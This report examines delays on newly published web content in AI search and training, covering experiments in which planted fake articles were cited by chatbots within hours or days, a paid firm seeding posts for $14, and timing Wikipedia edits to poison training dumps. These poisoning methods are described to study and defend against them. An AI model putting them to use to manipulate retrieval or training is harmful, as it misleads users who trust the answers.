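# Probation periods for new web content in AI systems

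## What is a probation period for new web content, and where could an AI system apply one?

A probation period for new web content is a time after publication during which an AI system excludes the content, gives it less weight or labels it as unchecked. Such a period may be useful because many chatbots and AI search engines now look up web pages before they answer, including pages published the same day, and almost anyone can publish one. Someone who wants to change what a chatbot says about a product or a politician can therefore post text where the system is likely to find it. This is a form of data poisoning, which means trying to change a model's output by placing content where the model will learn from it or retrieve it.

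Getting AI search platforms to cite made-up content does not take much skill. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept, wrote articles about it and posted them through ordinary accounts on public websites. Eight of the ten AI search platforms they tested cited the articles within seven days.

Editors have long held back new material until it is checked. Some language editions of Wikipedia hide an edit from ordinary readers until a reviewer approves it, and a newsroom may hold a report until a second source confirms it. A probation period would apply the same practice to new web content in AI systems. How it would work depends on which of two routes a page takes to reach the model.

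### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching web pages when a user asks a question so that the model can answer from them. Beforehand, a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages, finds the pages, and the search company stores processed copies in its index, the database that it searches. According to Liu and colleagues, when a question arrives, the system rewrites it into search queries, retrieves candidate pages, scores them for relevance and credibility, and passes the best passages to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. One question can lead to several searches. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system also searches for herbicides and ways to prevent weeds. A new page can therefore enter an answer through a query that the user never typed.

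The company could place a delay at any of these steps. It could set the crawler to skip very new pages, though it would then have no early copy to examine. It could crawl the page at once but keep it out of the index, or index it but rank it lower. It could also rank the page normally and remove it just before the model receives the passages, or pass it to the model and mark the citation. Delays near the end of the chain let the company compare the page with others during the wait, because it already has a copy.

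A hold on the index would not affect pages that an AI system fetches live for a user. OpenAI, for example, runs a separate agent, ChatGPT-User, which visits a page when a user's question calls for it, and the company notes that a site's robots.txt file (which tells crawlers what they may read) may not apply to such visits. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also keep the pages they fetch this way and reuse them for other users who ask about the same address. After a page changes, answers can reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. A system with a probation rule would therefore need to apply it to live fetches as well as to the index, and to check each page again before releasing it. Otherwise it might release a copy that the publisher has since corrected. For live fetches, a label seems better than a flat refusal,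 since a user who pastes in a link from this morning presumably wants this morning's page.

The site where the text first appears could also impose the wait. Prepublication review, a check before a contribution becomes public, would protect every AI system that draws on that site. But the sites that matter most do little of it. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms that AI search often cites or that many AI platforms share as sources. On 18 of them, review took minutes or caused no visible delay.

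### Training

New web content reaches users more slowly through training. A developer's crawler downloads pages in bulk. The developer saves them as a training snapshot, filters out spam, duplicates and other unwanted text, and trains a model on the rest. The public usually gets access to the model months after the crawler downloaded the pages. The model then answers from what it learned, often with no page to cite and no easy way to trace a sentence back to its source.

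Here the developer could leave every page below a certain age out of the snapshot. Or the developer could take the snapshot as usual, wait, and revisit the pages before training to drop whatever their publishers have since deleted or corrected. Without that second visit, the existing lag of several months is a poor substitute for probation, because the snapshot preserves each page as it stood on the day of the crawl. If moderators delete a hoax the next morning, it stays in the snapshot until someone rechecks the page.

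Mistakes are also harder to correct in a trained model than in a search index. A search company can remove a bad page from its index, and answers will stop using it once the stored copies expire. A model trained on that page retains what it learned until the developer retrains it or fixes it some other way.

A single crawl can collect content for both search and training. OpenAI uses one crawler, OAI-SearchBot, for search and another, GPTBot, for content that may be used in training. A site can allow one and block the other, but if it allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A minimum age for training data would then have to apply to the stored copy, because delaying the crawl would make search results less fresh.

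### The forms probation can take

The strict form of probation is a hold, in which the system does not use the content at all until a set time has passed or someone has completed a check. A hold is easy to state and audit, but it treats a weather warning the same way as a fake product review.

Ranking a new page lower is gentler. The page can still appear, but older pages rank above it unless it is a much better match. This works only when older pages exist. If someone invents a product or a scientific term, their page has no competition and comes first even when heavily demoted. Demotion is therefore probably least effective for invented topics, which are also the easiest to manipulate. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, once a platform had begun to cite their posts, 62.9% of its answers about an invented concept cited them, compared with 18.8% for an opinion topic that was already widely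 discussed.

The system can use the content with a visible label that marks it as hours old and unconfirmed. This avoids withholding true content but leaves readers to check it, which they rarely do. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Readers would at least see a label in the answer itself without clicking.

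Probation can also end on an event instead of a date, such as a reviewer approving the page or a second source confirming the claim. Corroboration counts only if the second source does not depend on the first, which is hard to judge from outside. As a test, Liu and colleagues paid $14 to a firm that sells visibility in AI answers. Within 28 minutes, the firm had published 13 posts about a made-up research topic on five platforms. A system that only counted sources would have treated these posts as corroboration.

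### Five kinds of age

"New" can refer to at least five things, and a rule based on the wrong one won't cover the content it was meant to cover. In an invented example, a town wiki has been at the same web address since 2009 and has had a page about the town bridge since 2019. This morning, a three-week-old account added a sentence to that page saying that the bridge failed a safety inspection. The county had reported the failure in 2021.

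| Kind of age | When the clock starts | In the example | Effect of a 30-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | The site first appears at its address | 2009 | Lets the sentence in |
| Page | The page first goes online | 2019 | Lets the sentence in |
| Account | The author registers | Three weeks ago | Keeps it out |
| Edit | The author saves the new wording | This morning | Keeps it out |
| Claim | Anyone first publishes the assertion | 2021 | Lets the sentence in |

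If the account's owner had made up the inspection, the first four rows would stay the same and only the claim's age would change, from five years to a few hours. Claim age is also the hardest of these ages to determine, because the system has to recognise the same claim in different words and find a trustworthy date for its first appearance. An old claim can still be false, as long-lived rumours show.

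Domain age is the easiest to measure but probably the least useful against this sort of posting. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users can publish on six to ten of the ten domains each AI search platform cited most. Reddit and YouTube are old domains, but users upload new text and video to them every day. Account age would catch more, but the publishing site holds that information, and an AI company may not have it. Some sites already set their own thresholds. Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, requires an account to have more than 1,000 followers and an average of 50 reads per article over the past month before it can publish.

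Search engineers have tracked different measures of web content's age separately for years. Internal Google documentation that leaked in 2024 lists separate fields for the age of a domain, the date of a page's last significant update, and an estimated content date that software infers from the text and related documents.

### Why waiting is not enough

A probation period helps only if someone examines the content during it; otherwise, the system just releases a false page later. A hold of length T stops only the bad content whose detection time, the time it takes someone to notice that it is false or malicious, is shorter than T. For example, if moderators and readers find half of all hoaxes within two days, a two-day hold stops at most half of them, and fewer if the AI company doesn't hear about some of the discoveries.

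A delay is also worthwhile only when evidence about the content arrives late, as when a moderator deletes the post, the person in the story objects, or a reporter calls the county and learns that no inspection took place. An automatic filter that needs a few seconds gives no reason to wait for days. Google, for example, checks pages that site owners submit through its indexing interface, but this check involves no probation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Indexing API* (2024) quotes the company's notice that all submissions go through "rigorous spam detection".

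Probation by an AI company leaves the page public, so those people can still find it. They may have less reason to look, though, if the false claim has not yet appeared in a chatbot's answers.

Any such rule can admit manipulation, because the wait was too short or nobody was checking for it, or shut out true information, including routine facts as well as news. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot* reports that OpenAI and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of websites, want AI search to find pages such as those listing current passport fees or a restaurant's opening hours. Few other sites may link to such a page, and sometimes no second source exists, so a rule that waits for corroboration could hold back the official page indefinitely. A rule that holds back edits would also delay corrections, and the system would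 keep answering from the wrong version in the meantime. A longer delay generally admits less manipulation but shuts out more true information, and the right balance depends on how quickly manipulation is detected.

### What the vendors publish

Neither OpenAI nor Google names a minimum age for new pages in its guidance to website owners. OpenAI states in *Publishers and Developers* that "any public website can appear in ChatGPT search", but a site's owner must not block the search crawler if its content is to appear in summaries. Under the guide to AI search features that Google (2026) announced in May, a page must be in the Search index and qualify to appear there with a text snippet, and its site must be included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Owners can use that Search Console setting to withdraw from the features, according to Google's *New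 opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

It remains unclear whether Anthropic, Perplexity or Microsoft has published a minimum age for new content, and the finding for OpenAI and Google should not be applied to them. Perplexity, ChatGPT and Google's AI search all cited posts by Liu and colleagues within a week of publication, which rules out a blanket hold of seven days or more at any of the three, at least in April 2026 and for posts on established sites. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy that its bots respect robots.txt, but this policy concerns permission to access pages, not their age. In their tests, Anthropic's fetcher read pages that the researchers had just created when the question contained the address. This shows that there was no hold on live fetching, but not whether new pages are held back from search results.

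A publisher's guide may leave out site age even if age affects ranking, because companies keep ranking details private, partly to make manipulation harder. The leaked Google documentation describes a field called hostAge, the earliest date on which Google saw any page on a site, and gives its purpose as "to sandbox fresh spam in serving time". This is close to probation by domain age, but the description mentions only fresh spam, so it fits a penalty for suspicious new sites at least as well as a wait for all new sites. SE Ranking's *Internal docs leak reveals Google myths and internal features* nevertheless treats the field as flatly contradicting Google's earlier denials that new sites go through a "sandbox". Google confirmed that the documents were real, according to heise online's *Accidental look behind the scenes*, but a spokesperson told MediaPost that people should not draw conclusions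 from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information". If Google still uses the field, it probably also affects Google's AI answers, which are built on its ordinary ranking.

The closest thing to a publicly stated precaution applies to search queries rather than pages. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that AI summaries may not appear for current events and breaking stories, where up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical. Google had also limited them for "data voids", searches for which the web has little good material. Users get ordinary links instead, which can still include new pages, and judge for themselves how far to trust them.

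Companies, meanwhile, are trying to get new content into AI search faster. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy described Cloudflare's plan to share signals with AI search companies about which pages are fresh and which have really changed, for use in search but not training. By October 2026, Search Engine Journal reported, a pilot on about 1% of Cloudflare's network had helped OpenAI find and index hundreds of millions of new pages, and the two companies were testing signals that flag harmful pages so that OpenAI can keep them out of an index. Cloudflare's chief executive says that OpenAI pays for the hints about changed pages (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). A probation rule for edits would need much the same information, because a system must detect that wording has changed before it can start the probation period.

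## How fast does newly published content reach AI answers?

New text can appear in an AI answer within about an hour of going online. It more often takes a few days, and some pages take weeks or never appear. The most careful measurements come from Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in China, who timed how long ten AI search platforms took to cite articles the team had made up. Journalists and marketers have run smaller tests, and the results are not all consistent.

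### Tracing an invented claim

To time how fast a new page reaches AI answers, researchers have to show that a chatbot took a claim from that page and not from somewhere else on the web. Liu and colleagues did this by writing articles about things that do not exist. One was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a way to reduce cavitation (bubbles forming in a liquid) in fuel tanks in microgravity. The articles credited it to a fictitious institute and gave it a fictitious success rate of 94.7%. An answer that contained one of these invented names or numbers had almost certainly drawn on the articles.

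Before publishing, they asked all ten platforms about each invented topic and calculated what they call its prior knowledge density:

PKD = (number of platforms that state at least one specific fact about the topic) ÷ 10

They accepted a topic only if this value was below 0.05. With ten platforms, the smallest value above zero is 0.1, so the rule required that no platform gave any information about the topic. For topics that people already discuss, they ran the same check on the markers instead.

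Four of the platforms (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) mainly serve the English-language web, and the other six (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao) mainly serve the Chinese-language web. In March 2026 the researchers asked each platform 120 ordinary questions and noted which sites it cited. In April they published 27 articles on three topics across nine of the sites the platforms cited often. Then they asked every platform the same five questions about each topic, every day for a week. They recorded separately whether an answer linked to one of their articles and whether it contained a marker, because a chatbot can cite a page without using it, or the reverse.

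Over the whole week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained a marker. These averages combine days before and after a platform had found the articles, as well as three topics with very different results.

| Topic | Platforms that cited the articles within seven days | Answers citing them, from the first citation on | Answers containing a marker, from the first citation on |
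|---|---|---|---|
| The invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An invented ergonomic keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table exclude platforms that never cited the articles, so 62.9% is not the chance that a new post gets cited. Some of the underlying figures also come from very few answers. Yuanbao's 100% citation rate for the protocol articles after the first citation is based on only five answers from one day.

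AI systems can also cite an article without repeating its content. Perplexity linked to the protocol articles in 37.1% of its later answers but never repeated a marker, while Doubao repeated markers in 65.7% of its answers. Repetition is the useful result for someone trying to change what a chatbot tells people, and a count of platforms that "cited" the text does not show this difference.

The researchers then repeated the exercise with ten more invented topics, including a soy-milk stall, a television show and a theme park. Each got one post on each of three sites. Nine of the ten produced a citation or a marker on at least one platform within a week. Markers appeared almost as often as citations this time, with 32.4% of 2,100 answers citing a post and 28.8% containing a marker. Only an aroma storage box failed, apparently because the platforms misread its name and searched for something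 else. With only ten topics, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 60% to 98%.

DeepSeek cited none of the posts in either round, although it had given citations for 87% of the ordinary questions in March. Those citations were also spread more widely than on any other platform, with its 20 most-cited sites receiving only 20.5% of them, compared with 70.8% on Wenxin. Posts on a handful of popular sites may therefore have been less likely to reach it, though this is a guess. The result does show that an AI system can search the web without picking up all such posts.

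### From an hour to several days

For the invented protocol, the gap between publication and first citation ranged from 24 hours to more than five days, depending on the platform. Doubao cited it on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin first cited it between the third and fifth days. In the follow-up, four topics were first cited on day one and five on day two. Liu and colleagues asked their questions once a day, so these tests could not have detected a gap shorter than a day.

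The publishing sites added almost nothing to these times. The researchers had tried to open three accounts on each of 22 sites and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. On 18 of the sites, review took minutes or was not noticeable. Three others did not let an ordinary new account publish at all. Reddit was the only site open to newcomers where review time varied, and its communities also delete many posts. NetEase, a Chinese portal, makes people wait a week to register an account, but their posts then go through in minutes.

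The fastest case on record is the $14 purchase described earlier. An hour after the firm had finished posting, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the invented markers, which no platform had produced before the purchase. This was one order about one topic, confirmed on one platform, so it shows what is possible but not how often such orders succeed. The researchers found 13 firms advertising such services, some of which reported hundreds of clients.

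The firm posted from older accounts with visible histories, mostly on unrelated commercial subjects, so a probation rule based on account age would probably have let every post through. A rule based on sudden changes of subject, or on near-identical posts appearing on several sites at the same time, might have worked better, though the researchers have not tested one.

A demonstration for Chinese television had a similar result. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) describes how an industry insider, at the request of the state broadcaster CCTV, invented a smartwatch called the Apollo-9, with fake specifications and reviews. The setup took only hours, and a popular chatbot was soon recommending the watch. Three days later, several platforms were recommending it. A broadcaster has every reason to show an attempt that worked, so the demonstration adds little to the Fudan team's measurements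 beyond showing that the effect extends to shopping advice.

Content can take longer to disappear from AI answers than to appear in them. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles on day 11 and kept asking questions until day 15. Citations fell, but over those last four days Doubao was still citing the deleted protocol articles and several other platforms occasionally did so too, probably from cached copies. Nobody knows how much longer this continued. A hoax published without a probation period can therefore keep doing harm after a moderator removes it. If moderators need two days to find a hoax and the platform takes four more to stop citing it, a two-day hold prevents six days of exposure.

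### A hot-dog ranking on a personal website

In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and published it on his own website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place, and listed invented people and real colleagues who had agreed to it below him. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), which summarises his BBC story, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking within a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

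Germain also made up a group of traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. Scientific American interviewed him after his story came out, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, and the presenter searched for the officers during the interview. Google's AI Overview named two, one in Portland and one in Miami, neither of whom exists. By then Germain had contacted Google and OpenAI, and both had told him they knew of the problem and were working on it.

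This is good evidence that a single page on a little-read site can be enough, but poor evidence of how often that happens, because nobody knows how many people have tried the same thing and failed without reporting it. The subject was also an easy one. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show practically no searches for it, so there was nothing to compete with and hardly anyone to mislead. Germain is concerned because he found the same weakness in answers people do rely on, including one about a medical product that drew on a fake study that a company had put online.

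It is unclear why Claude did not repeat the ranking. It may have searched a different index, or found the page and classified it as a joke. Liu and colleagues did not include Claude among the ten platforms they tested, so their experiments cannot explain the result, and one silly ranking is weak evidence that any chatbot is resistant.

### Why one personal site worked and another did not

Germain's success is hard to reconcile with another result from the Fudan team. They put 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site, and none of the ten platforms they tested, including ChatGPT and Google AI, cited any of them within a week.

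The posts were part of a test of whether it matters where a text is published. The researchers picked five real but little-visited travel destinations and wrote two matching articles about each, with different markers. One went on a site that AI platforms often cite, the other on a site that they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site showed up first. The researchers then kept adding posts to the rarely or never cited sites to see how many it would take for one to appear. It took at least 20, and on the WordPress site none had appeared after 40.

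Place of publication is the only explanation anyone has tested, in a comparison that kept wording, length and timing roughly equal. The test used only five pairs, and the researchers warn that they did not try every topic on every kind of site. Place of publication also cannot explain Germain's case, since his personal website was presumably not one that any chatbot relied on heavily either. The remaining explanations are guesses, though some are more plausible than others.

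Competition seems the most likely explanation. No other page discussed hot-dog-eating journalists, but the travel destinations are real, and other people had written at least something about them. Each WordPress post also competed with the researchers' own article about the same place on a better-placed site. The Fudan team did not report testing an invented topic published only on a self-hosted site, which would have been closer to what Germain did.

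A site's history may also matter. Search engines may already have been visiting Germain's website for years. Liu and colleagues classed their WordPress site by how seldom AI platforms cited it, so the effect of its age is unknown. Deana Burke, a marketer, came closer to testing a new domain. According to it-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*, she bought a web address on July 2, 2026, built a three-page website for a deodorant brand that did not exist, published one Substack post, and then left everything alone. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and other chatbots began to recommend the brand about three weeks later.

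Burke's content took three weeks to appear and Germain's took one day, which is what one would expect if new domains start at a disadvantage. But Burke's product had real rivals, and the chatbots may have found it through the Substack post, so her test does not isolate the effect of the domain's age. It does suggest that a week is too short to conclude that a page will never appear in AI answers. The Fudan team might have seen some of their WordPress posts appear if they had watched for a month.

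When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that put her first in a later contest, the chatbot kept naming Germain. He thinks he won because his BBC story and a few blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC story said it was false. That could explain why he stayed on top, but not what happened in the first 24 hours, before the BBC story came out.

Google and OpenAI may also have changed something between February and the Fudan experiments a couple of months later. A fairly inexpensive test could settle most of this: publish comparable invented claims on the same day on an old personal site, a new one and a popular platform, then check AI answers for two months. If content on new domains does take about three weeks to appear, search engines already apply something like a probation period to those domains, and the gap left to close is on old domains where anyone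 can post.

### Did false answers rise when chatbots gained live search?

Access to fresh web content may have made chatbots less accurate on the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of its tests in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. NewsGuard blames the move to live search, which it says led the chatbots to treat unreliable pages as credible.

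For the audit, NewsGuard takes ten false claims circulating online and writes three prompts for each (Euronews, 2025). One is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is malicious, meaning it is written to get around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard then counts each response as a debunk, a repetition of the falsehood or a failure to answer.

That last category accounts for much of the apparent doubling. In August 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time, and in August 2025 they never did. Since the three categories add up to 100%, the share of debunks must have risen too, from 51% to 65%, and The Decoder also notes that debunking improved. Excluding refusals, the share of false answers rose by about a third, from 26% (18 of every 69) to 35%. Part of that rise may come from the chatbots attempting harder questions that they used to avoid.

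Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) lists both the addition of search and the drop in refusals among the changes AI makers had made since the previous year's audit. The models themselves had also changed. Comparing audits from two dates can't separate the effects of these changes. That would require asking the same chatbot the same questions with search on and then off.

Another difficulty is that the results vary widely from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-claim rate of 20%, compared with the widely reported 35% in August. That one-month rise was nearly as large as the rise NewsGuard reported for the whole year. With only ten claims in each audit, a few difficult ones can move the average for every chatbot at once. In January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*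 (2026). These figures don't look like a steady rise since chatbots gained live search.

NewsGuard also stands to gain commercially if the problem looks serious. It picks the test claims from its own database of falsehoods (beSpacific, *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*), and its download form for the audits invites readers to ask about working with the company. In a 2025 press release, NewsGuard calls the audit "the standardized monthly benchmark" for how AI tools handle false claims. This commercial interest does not make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to look for tests by other people.

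The results of those tests vary widely. Researchers from Manchester and Bern tried 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to UTS (2025). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, asked chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers referred to Russian state or pro-Kremlin media, Odessa Journal reports, with a little over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for malicious ones. These percentages measure references rather than repeated falsehoods, so they can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's. But they do show that the wording of a question has a large effect on the answer, and a third of NewsGuard's prompts imitate a person who wants the chatbot to misbehave.

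The most useful recent comparison is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), for which NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026, NewsGuard's researchers asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each narrative, and NPR's reporters graded the answers. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the plain links. Google's summaries mostly debunked the claims, but Microsoft Bing's mostly did not. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context, and that few people ask such questions.

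NPR's result counts against the idea that live search by itself makes chatbots worse than the web they search. It is weaker evidence of how chatbots handle a falsehood in its first hours. Some of the narratives had been around since December 2025, and NewsGuard had fact-checked every one, so the chatbots often had a correction to find. Claude also did worse than the hot-dog story might suggest. State-aligned sources appeared more often in its answers when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded.

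### Why topics with little coverage are most exposed

A page about an invented subject has no competition in the search results, not even a correction, and the model is less able to detect false claims in it. The model has usually learned enough about a familiar subject in training to detect when a page contradicts everything else. But, as Futurism explains, its training data contained nothing relevant about journalists who eat hot dogs.

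The three topics in the table above fit this account. Eight platforms cited the content on the invented protocol, while three cited the content on the familiar question about junior programmers. Only three cited the content on the keyboard, though it was just as fictitious as the protocol. This is likely because the researchers asked what a shopper would ask, such as which keyboard to buy or whether one was suitable, and pages about real keyboards can answer those questions. Citation seems to depend on how many other pages could answer the question, so a new name doesn't help much when many already do. Liu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated a single cause, because the subject, the amount of competition and the type of question all changed together.

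Burke's fake deodorant brand followed the same pattern. Dataiads, a vendor with an interest in the subject, reports that ChatGPT put the brand first in all four answers to two very specific questions. On 13 broader questions, an established brand kept its lead, and Claude and Gemini never mentioned the fake one.

Political subjects have data voids too, and researchers disagree about how large a role deliberate manipulation plays. One view is that pro-Kremlin networks publish huge numbers of articles so that chatbots will absorb them, a practice known as LLM grooming. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence for this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, the Manchester and Bern study mentioned above. They argue that chatbots refer to Kremlin-linked sites mainly where credible sources have left a gap. *Talking points*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's report (Maristany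 de las Casas, 2025), treats these gaps as the target of the grooming, which would make the two explanations hard to separate. According to Lawfare, such targeting can work by spreading a story through fringe outlets with the same unusual terms each time, until anyone who searches for those terms finds little else.

Ridl sees no real conflict with NewsGuard's figures, arguing that chatbots often repeat an obscure falsehood until it attracts attention and fact-checks are published. If so, the same chatbot will have very different error rates when tested on obscure claims and on famous ones, which may partly explain why the audits disagree so much.

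When little has been published on a topic, a single source may be enough to inform an AI answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR of cases in which the only debunk of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and the AI tool found it and relayed its contents. But Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

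Breaking news produces temporary gaps in reliable information. NewsGuard (2025) found that 40% of responses in June 2025 either repeated a falsehood or gave no answer, and noted that reliable information was often scarce or arrived later than the false claims. A short probation period gives reliable coverage time to appear, because reporters are already working on the story and will probably publish within hours or days. Nobody is working on a story about a fake deodorant or a hot-dog contest. If Germain had not revealed his joke, a 30-day hold would have delayed his page by 30 days, and it would still have been the only one on the subject afterward.

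## Would holding data back protect training?

Holding data back can protect training if people correct the source during the wait and the developer then applies the corrections to its copy. Wikipedia's editors make many such corrections, but most of the web has no one doing this, and there is little sign that developers collect the corrections that do exist.

### Edits that outlive their correction

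The proposal comes from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They were concerned about bad edits that Wikipedia's editors soon remove but a training snapshot keeps. For example, someone might add a false sentence to an article at 11:55, before Wikipedia's system copies the article at noon. If an editor deletes the sentence at 12:20, visitors could see it for only 25 minutes, but every developer who trains on that snapshot gets it.

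Wikipedia forbids crawlers to scrape its live pages and instead offers regular snapshots, called dumps, to people who want the text in bulk. When Carlini and colleagues studied these dumps, English Wikipedia produced two a month on a published schedule. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before it was copied into a dump. The researchers call this frontrunning.

The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. The estimate depends partly on how long editors take to revert, or undo, a bad edit. The researchers measured this over 18 months of edits, identifying reverts by phrases in the editors' comments. About 32% of the reverts came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

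The 6.5% estimates what an attacker could have done, since the team made no edits of its own. It leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive addresses, which would probably stop anyone who tried to edit millions of articles. The researchers also used hindsight to choose the best moment to edit. But they allowed the attacker only one attempt per article and used cautious assumptions about timing. For someone who cares about a single article, the figure may be more useful as an average chance of about one in fifteen per attempt.

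Other languages tend to be more exposed. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 of them and found a median of 8.2% and a range of 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Multilingual training sets also rely on Wikipedia more than English ones do. One early multilingual model, a version of Google's BERT, was trained entirely on Wikipedia.

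### Random order and a one-day hold

Carlini and colleagues suggest two defences. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker cannot tell when a particular article's turn will come. They put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If copying takes 24 hours, a single bad edit is on the page for 2.5 of them, and the chance that the snapshot misses it is

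1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896

or 89.5% as the paper gives it. This is probably a little optimistic. According to the same paper, about a tenth of reverts come more than a day after the edit. Those alone would add at least 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 hours to the average, which leaves almost no room for the many reverts that come between an hour and a day. The calculation also assumes that the attacker gives up after one revert. Someone who keeps restoring the sentence from new accounts has a better chance.

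The other defence is a hold, in which Wikipedia would copy an article, keep the copy back for a time T longer than the detection time, merge in the corrections editors made during T, and then publish the snapshot. The system could accept corrections only from trusted editors, since an attacker could otherwise use the hold to remove accurate text. It would also have to exclude ordinary new edits, or the attacker would wait until just before the hold ended to make a malicious edit.

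Even a one-day hold would make a large difference. According to the paper, editors revert half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. If 100 bad edits were made five minutes before the snapshot, a one-day hold would cut the number that survive from 50 to 10.

That calculation covers only edits that somebody eventually reverted. If editors never noticed another 20 for every 100 they caught, holding data back would cut the number of surviving edits from 70 to 30, a little over twofold instead of fivefold. Carlini and colleagues also warn that detection time varies between articles. An attacker could choose a quiet article or a language with few moderators, or make changes so slight that reviewers see nothing wrong.

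A much larger count suggests a longer tail of late reverts. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, the Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) analysed 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia wikis to decide how far back a database should look for reverts.

| Time since the edit | Share of all reverts made by then |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 55% |
| 7 days | 62% |
| 30 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 77% |
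| 1 year | 87% |

The two studies counted different things, so these numbers are not directly comparable with 90% in a day, although they look far worse. Carlini and colleagues looked for comments that mention a revert and assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it, which makes the times look shorter. The engineer counted every time a page returned to exactly its earlier text, which includes disputes between honest editors and, probably, mass changes by bots. In some of Wikimedia's smaller dictionaries, more than 96% of reverts came in a later calendar month than the edit, which does not look like ordinary cleanup of vandalism.

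The detection time for vandalism alone probably lies between the two. In both sets of figures, most of the benefit seems to come from the first day or two of a hold. In the engineer's count, extending a hold from two days to thirty would reduce the share of reverts made after it ends from 45% to 30%.

### Has Wikimedia adopted either defence?

There is no public sign that Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, holds back new content from its dumps. Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia researchers about the problem and later about the defences, and the researchers acknowledged the vulnerability. Wikimedia has since rebuilt the system that produces the dumps, but for other reasons. The project description on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker, says that the new system will let Wikimedia guarantee a level of service and retire the old one (*Production-level file export (aka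 dump) of MW Content in XML*). Some of the project's subtasks are restricted, so Wikimedia could have added a hold without announcing it.

The new exports come with better checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A checksum is a short code, computed from a file's contents, that a developer can use to confirm that a download matches the file Wikimedia published. It can't detect a false sentence that was already in an article when the system exported it.

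Wikimedia also stopped its mid-month dumps in January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). With one dump a month, an attacker has half as many dumps to target, though each one stays the latest for longer. The new system builds its dumps from a stored table of page text, which is updated hourly and reconciled daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. It is unclear whether this makes an attacker's edit easier or harder to time.

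Developers could apply a hold without waiting for Wikimedia to do it, because Wikimedia publishes the full history of every page. They could take each article as it stood 30 days before the export and remove whatever editors reverted over the next 30 days. The history files are much larger than those with only current text, but they are free.

At least one well-documented training set simply uses the most recent version of each page. The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, takes its Wikimedia pages this way from the March 2025 dumps, according to *wikimedia_filtered*, the description of that portion on Hugging Face. If a page's most recent version contained vandalism when the dump was made, this method would select it.

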